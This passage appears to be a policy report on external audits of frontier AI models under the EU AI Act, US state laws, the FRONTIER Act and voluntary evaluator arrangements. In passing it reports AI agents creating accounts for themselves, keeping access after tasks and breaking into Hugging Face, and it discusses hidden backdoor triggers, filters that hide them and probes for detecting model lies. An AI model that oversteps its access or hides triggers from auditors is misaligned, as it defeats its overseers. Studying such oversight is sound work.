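Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, two powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation a provider must keep and any further information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts to do the work and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to the same maximum as for other breaches.

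The AI Office could use these powers, enforceable since August 2026, to investigate all three problems in a model with systemic risk. It could ask for the dates of changes to the model's safeguards, have experts search the model for a backdoor, or ask for evidence that a withdrawn version is no longer running. But it needs some reason to ask, and the provider gets notice. Neither article lets officials enter a company's offices unannounced, so a dishonest provider would have time to restore its usual prompt before the tests began.

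The European Commission started preparing well before August. In 2025 it adopted rules for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts and invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to announce each request or evaluation, so the public may hear of one only if it leads to a fine or a recall.

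National authorities will have broader powers over high-risk systems once those rules apply in December 2027. Under Article 74, providers must give them full access to the technical documentation and to the training and testing data. The authorities can get source code too, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. EU product-safety law also lets them inspect without warning. An authority could, for example, examine the data used to train and test a recruitment tool that gives trade union members low scores.

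### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter lets people outside government examine models with systemic risk. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the evaluators should see that too.

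The version with few safeguards is especially useful for finding hidden triggers. If a secret phrase makes a model explain how to build a weapon, a filter in the public product may block the answer every time. Tests of that product would then miss the trigger until someone found a way round the filter or the company relaxed it.

Signatories must not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, because the models could then learn to pass those particular tests. They also must not sue evaluators or block their accounts for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. Signatories can delay publication by at most 30 business days after they learn of the findings, and can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

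This is much more than most researchers get from an ordinary account. But the signatory sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and Measure 3.5 doesn't give them training data, change logs or interviews. It also exempts models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Appendix 3.5 of the Code separately requires signatories to have qualified outsiders carry out some of the model evaluations in their risk assessments. A signatory that searches early enough and still finds nobody qualified can go ahead without them.

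### State audit laws

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly audits of their "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock et al.). That section requires developers to publish a safety framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the company has done what it promised.

This audit could still expose undisclosed changes. If a framework requires a new risk assessment for any update that improves a model's hacking skills, the auditor can pick several updates and ask to see the assessments. But a company with a lax framework could pass easily. An update that only made a chatbot flatter its users would probably fall outside the audit, because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risk.

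The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certified model would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This defence could have protected the developer even if the certifier had missed a backdoor. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published information about them and taken reports of misconduct. The bill would not have required any company to undergo an audit, so any such requirement would have had to come from other laws.

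### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill also known as H.R. 9925, would require two kinds of review nationally.

| | Compliance audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
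| Question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are its framework, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
| Timing | Every year | Continuing |
| Reviewer | A competent third party | An organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce |

The compliance auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the audit. The ongoing assessment goes further than the Illinois audit because it evaluates whether the framework is adequate, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. It could cover an internal agent that kept its access after finishing a task, if keeping that access created a catastrophic risk.

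The Department of Commerce would also set criteria for a "substantial modification". The bill defines this by how a developer deploys its model, with examples such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. That definition fits some system-layer changes better than California's undefined term does, but it fits retraining less well. Under the bill, reportable incidents would include unauthorised changes to a model's weights and a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

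A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods, while statutory rules would soon be out of date. But developers would choose which verifier to hire, so verifiers might also compete to be the least demanding. The threat of losing a licence reduces that risk, but perhaps only after something has gone wrong. Fathom itself wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier.

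Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the bill would have required compliance audits every six months instead of once a year. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July and that it went to two House committees the same day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September he hoped for a hearing in November.

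*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and it would override only state laws that are less strict. This matters for Illinois because Trahan's office had earlier told Saxena that the legislation would federalise the three states' frontier laws. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

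### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Companies have also voluntarily promised to allow external audits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord cannot be enforced in court, so an auditor who was refused a change log would have no legal remedy under it.

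Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had already pledged to accept embedded evaluators, independent experts who usually work in a company's offices with much the same access as an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, and Altman promised employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Government inspectors already work inside American banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, but they have legal authority to do so.

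In the first of two trials, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In the second, METR and Redwood Research investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that this investigation was limited, because its three researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

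Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously inside a company and examine at least how it monitors its agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended. The company would have to give evaluators any information they requested or explain its specific reason for refusing. An evaluator at OpenAI in June 2026 might have noticed that agents had created accounts for themselves and asked why the accounts still existed. No statute would have required OpenAI to answer, but the evaluator could have publicly reported any failure to do so.

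### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

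Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain business from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. That doesn't make the scale less useful, but even level 4 is about deception by the company. It would not guarantee that the auditor had found a backdoor the company didn't know about, and such backdoors are hard to find even with access to the weights.

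### How much access, data and compute an audit takes

Arguments about audits usually concern how far an auditor may look inside a model. Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, and also from more data (queries to the model) and more compute. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learned to do the audit from examples with known answers, and ran each combination of access, data and compute 64 times.

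The first task was to estimate a fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

For example, a loan model that approves 62% of one group and 50% of the other has a gap of 0.12. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and let the probe send each one between 4 and 100 queries. With larger probes, the extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the model's outputs.

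In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A black-box probe given only the final yes or no scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and more queries did not help. Giving the probe the raw score behind each answer raised its result by 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

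The third task was to detect lies by four large language models:

| What the probe had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to more than one layer added very little on average. A company reluctant to open its whole model might therefore agree to reveal one layer, and the auditor would lose little on this kind of task.

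The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie some probes did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. This is discouraging for anyone looking for an unknown hidden trigger, because they have no examples of it to train a probe on.

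The exact figures should not be written directly into law, because the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features and a better probe might need fewer resources. But the experiments show that the access an auditor needs depends on what she is investigating. An auditor checking a recruitment tool for bias may need 10,000 free queries more than the weights, while one who suspects the company of doctoring its answers needs to inspect the model itself.

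### Security and trade secrets

Companies reasonably object that every auditor is another person who could steal or leak a valuable model. Model weights are easy to copy once someone has them, and an embedded evaluator may come across secrets unrelated to the evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that even API access can help someone extract training data or imitate a model.

The usual way to protect confidential information during an audit is to have the auditor inspect the model on the developer's premises. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could require this and restrict copying and note-taking. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, supervision, and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a competitor. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers, and the security firms they hire to test their networks by attacking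 them.

These measures answer most of the objection, but they can also weaken an audit. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare this year's filter settings with last year's. The company could let her take notes and keep them in a locked room for her next visit, which would protect its secrets without making her start again. Charnock and colleagues mention that companies may also be reluctant because they fear evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or unlawful. Companies may present that fear as a security concern, so it is useful to require them to give specific reasons for refusing access.

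### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned those auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients.

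Experimental evidence also suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

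The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this solution. It would bar a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could hire a different one the next year. The EU's Digital Services Act has similar rules for the yearly audits of very large online platforms. It also bars an auditor from providing related services for a year before and after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

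Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, a non-profit body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards, and research into other ways of paying auditors. Paying them from a central fund looks like the best option, based on the evidence from Gujarat. Such a fund would be harder to run for AI, though, because few organisations can audit a frontier model and many of them already work with the companies. Checking the auditors' work would also take longer, since repeating a search for hidden triggers could take weeks, whereas an inspector can recheck a chimney in an afternoon.

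### A yearly audit of a system that changes every week

If a company changes its chatbot every week, an auditor who tests it for two weeks a year will see two or three of about 52 versions. That auditor would almost certainly have missed the edit to Grok's prompt, which was live for only a few hours. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

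An auditor can check how the company handles changes instead of testing every version. Suppose the company makes 300 changes a year and 15 of them skip a required safety review. If she draws 60 changes at random from a complete log, she has about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 15. One yearly visit would then be enough to show that the company's controls don't work reliably.

The calculation fails if the log is incomplete, and an insider who bypasses the review may well not record his edit. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. An auditor can reconstruct an edit from last March if the system recorded it automatically, but not if an employee wrote the log the week before the audit.

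Brundage and colleagues propose combining slow and fast checks. Auditors would examine management and safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in between. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they changed. A finding about a particular snapshot and filter version, for example, would lapse if either were replaced. Many findings would lapse quickly, which would inconvenience companies that want to advertise them, but customers would know which ones still applied.

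### What the public should learn

Proposals differ on who should control the published report. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether any removal affected the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would see the full version.

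The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and to justify each redaction. The bill is not quite consistent about what the government would see. One clause would give officials the redacted report, while another would require the developer to give them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

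The case for secrecy is strongest for details that would help an attacker, such as a way to switch off the monitoring of agents, and much weaker for the scope of the audit. A report could list the versions examined, the dates, the kinds of access and any requests the company refused, and none of this would help anyone break in. If a report says only that a company "substantially complied" with its framework, readers can't tell whether the auditor ever saw the system prompt.

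### Contract terms that restrict testing

Researchers without audit rights can still test public products, but the provider's terms may restrict this. Of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied, Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking, although it had the highest percentage score on their transparency scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict developing competing products with their services, and a company could plausibly apply that wording to benchmarking. The hosting company Together AI also forbids benchmarking.

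A researcher who measured Cohere's refusal rate every month to look for undisclosed changes could therefore lose her account. Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's 2025 decision to cut off OpenAI's API access as evidence that the broader clauses matter too. Press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns, but Anthropic told *Wired* that it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which weakens the example. Still, a university researcher has less bargaining power than OpenAI and may not want to risk a dispute over an ambiguous clause.

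Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect people who test AI services in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, as long as testers follow good practice and victims of real harm still have a remedy.

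Measure 3.5 already gives some evaluators part of this protection, but only for models with systemic risk whose providers have signed the Code. A general safe harbour would help the researcher who runs monthly tests. The non-commercial condition could still exclude an airline checking whether its chatbot's model had changed, even though the airline may be the first to notice and its passengers rely on the answers.
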